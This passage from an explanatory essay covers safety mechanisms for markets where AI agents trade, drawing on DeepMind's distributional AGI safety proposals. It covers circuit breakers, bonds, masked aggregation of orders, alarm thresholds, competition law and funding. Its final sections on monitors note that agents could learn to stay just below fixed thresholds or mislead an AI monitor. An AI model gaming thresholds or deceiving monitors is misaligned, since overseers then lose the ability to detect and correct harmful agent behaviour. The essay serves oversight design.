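*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests that agents should trade inside specially designed markets. The Google DeepMind researchers are mainly concerned that many limited agents could together match a human at most tasks without anyone noticing, but much of their proposal would also apply to agents that trade coffee.

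In such a market, every agent would register an ID tied to its legal owner. All its contact with the outside world would go through monitored gateways, and other agents could check its reputation. If trading became unusually fast or one group bought up too much, circuit breakers would respond in steps, perhaps first raising fees or slowing down the busiest agents, and only later pausing everything except essential activity. A tamper-resistant log would let investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents.

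An agent might also have to deposit a bond before taking on important work, and lose it for malicious or negligent behaviour. Suppose an agent's owner could gain €2,000 by cheating and the market catches one cheat in ten. The bond would have to exceed €20,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average, which a small supplier might not be able to afford. A bond also wouldn't have prevented the coffee shortage, because none of the 20 shops had cheated.

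Tomašev and colleagues see a risk that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so that less careful competitors take their customers. Company boards in Critch's story face the same pressure and give up their reviews to keep pace. Tomašev and colleagues propose a safety certificate valuable enough that its holder can charge more, although they acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

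Markets where agents trade can't be sealed off from the real economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) acknowledges that a fully isolated market would be useless and that any connection could let a crisis spread. A supply chain needs that connection because its purpose is to move physical goods.

Many of the individual measures have a track record elsewhere. Website certificates, card refunds and stock exchange circuit breakers have worked for years, with known weaknesses. Some measures have also worked in simulations with agents, such as budget limits in the beer game and an outside enforcement mechanism against collusion. But Tomašev and colleagues write that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice. No trial of the full package with agents from separate companies seems to have been published.

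### Adding up orders without revealing them

A monitor could track total orders without learning how much each company ordered. Suppose three competing wholesalers order 120, 80 and 200 cases of coffee from the same factory. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, called a mask. One adds it to its order and the other subtracts it.

| | Wholesaler A | Wholesaler B | Wholesaler C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
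| True order | 120 | 80 | 200 | 400 |
| Mask shared by A and B | +57 | −57 | | 0 |
| Mask shared by A and C | +310 | | −310 | 0 |
| Mask shared by B and C | | +145 | −145 | 0 |
| Number sent to the monitor | 487 | 168 | −255 | 400 |

The masks cancel out, so the monitor gets the correct total of 400. To hide their individual orders, the companies can draw their masks at random from 0 to 999 and let their results wrap around at 1,000, like a clock. C would then send 745 instead of −255. The monitor would get a sum of 1,400 and drop the thousand. Any number from 0 to 999 would be equally likely whatever C had ordered, so 745 on its own reveals nothing about C's order. The companies would choose new masks every week.

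The shops could report their sales in the same way. Suppose their total sales over four weeks are 390, 410, 395 and 405 cases, while the wholesalers' total orders are 400, 440, 400 and 360. Both average 400, but the variance is 62.5 for sales and 800 for orders, a ratio of 12.8. An alarm could sound when this ratio exceeds the amplification that ordinary forecasting causes.

The method has practical weaknesses. If C fails to report, the masks no longer cancel out and the total is meaningless, although researchers at Google published a version in 2017 that still works when participants drop out. If A and B share their orders with each other, they can subtract them from the total and learn C's. Masks also don't prevent a company from lying, so someone would have to compare the totals with delivery records occasionally.

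A total can also stay steady while individual companies' orders change sharply. If wholesalers A, B and C order 20, 80 and 300 cases the next week, the total is still 400, but A's agent may have broken down and C's may be hoarding. The monitor could ask each company to report the size of its change under a mask, ignoring whether it went up or down. Those changes would add up to 200 cases, revealing the disturbance.

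But every extra total reveals more information. With three companies, the sum of the orders, the sum of their squares and the sum of their cubes are enough to work out all three orders, though not which company placed which.

In the medicine shortage, total orders jumped from 1,050 packs to 1,750, so this kind of alarm would have worked. But it would not have shown that the hospitals had only a day's supply left, so somebody would still have had to call the wholesaler's customers and ask.

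### False alarms and missed shortages

The monitor also needs a threshold for its alarm. Suppose the ratio of order swings to sales swings averages 4 in a calm week and 6 when a shortage is building. In both cases it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A year has 50 calm weeks and two in which a shortage is building. A false alarm costs the companies €10,000 in staff time and delayed orders, and missing one of the two dangerous weeks costs €500,000.

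| Alarm sounds above | False alarms a year | Dangerous weeks missed, out of 2 | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0.05 | €273,000 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 0.3 | €238,000 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1 | €511,000 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 1.7 | €842,000 |

A threshold of 5 is the cheapest of the four, but more than 80% of its alarms would still be false. If the weekly errors are independent, averaging the ratio over four weeks would cut the standard deviation to 0.5 and reduce both false alarms and misses from 16% to about 2%. But the shortage might end before four weeks of data had come in.

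Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so they recommend hidden triggers that change over time. This secrecy would make it harder for companies to prepare for an alarm or to check that they were treated fairly. Companies could perhaps agree publicly on what happens after an alarm and let an independent auditor check the hidden triggers.

### Competition law and shared data

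Competing companies can get into legal trouble by sharing data, even through a third party. The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them keep rents high. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to set current rents. The company could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor would check its compliance.

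The settlement binds RealPage, not coffee wholesalers, but it shows what worries the authorities. Year-old orders would be useless for stopping this week's shortage. But if the wholesalers learned each week that total orders had risen, each might raise its prices, expecting the others to do the same.

In 2023, US authorities withdrew their guidance on safe ways to share statistics. It had called for data more than three months old from at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than 25% of any figure. The coffee monitor would meet none of these conditions, since it uses current data from three companies, and C places half of the orders.

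The companies could reduce the risk by keeping the totals from each other and from anyone who sets prices. They would receive only an alarm and an instruction to stop building up stock. They could still learn something about the market from an alarm, so they would be wise to ask the authorities first. The European Commission set a precedent in April 2020, when it gave drug makers written reassurance that they could cooperate, under certain conditions, to prevent shortages of hospital medicines during the pandemic.

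### Paying for the monitor and acting across borders

Suppose a monitor costs €500,000 a year and saves 100 companies €20,000 each. If they split the cost equally, each pays €5,000 to save €20,000. But a company that refuses to pay still benefits from steadier orders, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A trading platform could solve this by including the cost in its fees. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest risk-based insurance premiums and small taxes on agents' transactions. The long dispute over the US share-trading audit trail suggests that companies would argue about any such arrangement.

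No regulator can order a factory in Vietnam, a wholesaler in Germany and a software vendor in California all to slow down. But the companies could agree by contract to honour a stop signal as a condition of trading on a platform, and the platform could suspend any that ignored it. They would also have to agree on who pays if the signal was a mistake. The contract wouldn't bind companies outside the platform, and a supplier that nobody can replace could probably refuse the condition.

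### Who watches the monitor

Agents may deal with each other too often for people to follow, so Tomašev and colleagues expect AI systems to do some of the monitoring. But people who can't understand what the agents are doing may not understand why an AI monitor rates their actions as safe either. The monitor could also make the same mistakes as the agents if it runs on a similar model, or the agents could mislead it. Whoever controlled the monitor would have power over the whole market, which Tomašev and colleagues call the risk of capture.

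According to National Law Review, the US agencies' practices for addressing some of these dangers include deliberately attacking monitors to find weaknesses, keeping agents away from the monitoring logs, and treating agents' output as a possible attack on the monitor. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should also check them.

Monitoring the chain is also easier than understanding all of it, because a monitor only has to detect when orders and sales diverge, not predict what each agent will do. Anyone can check the addition behind the masked totals, and the companies can test the alarm by replaying an old shortage. But a simple formula catches only the kinds of trouble its designers thought to measure. An AI monitor might detect stranger problems, such as agents taking turns depleting one supplier, but it would be harder to tell whether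 it was right.

The companies could use both a simple alarm and an AI monitor, and give them different powers. The alarm could switch agents to a reduced mode automatically, because people can verify why it went off. The AI monitor could only flag problems for a person to investigate, so a mistake would usually waste a few hours of someone's time instead of delaying a delivery.
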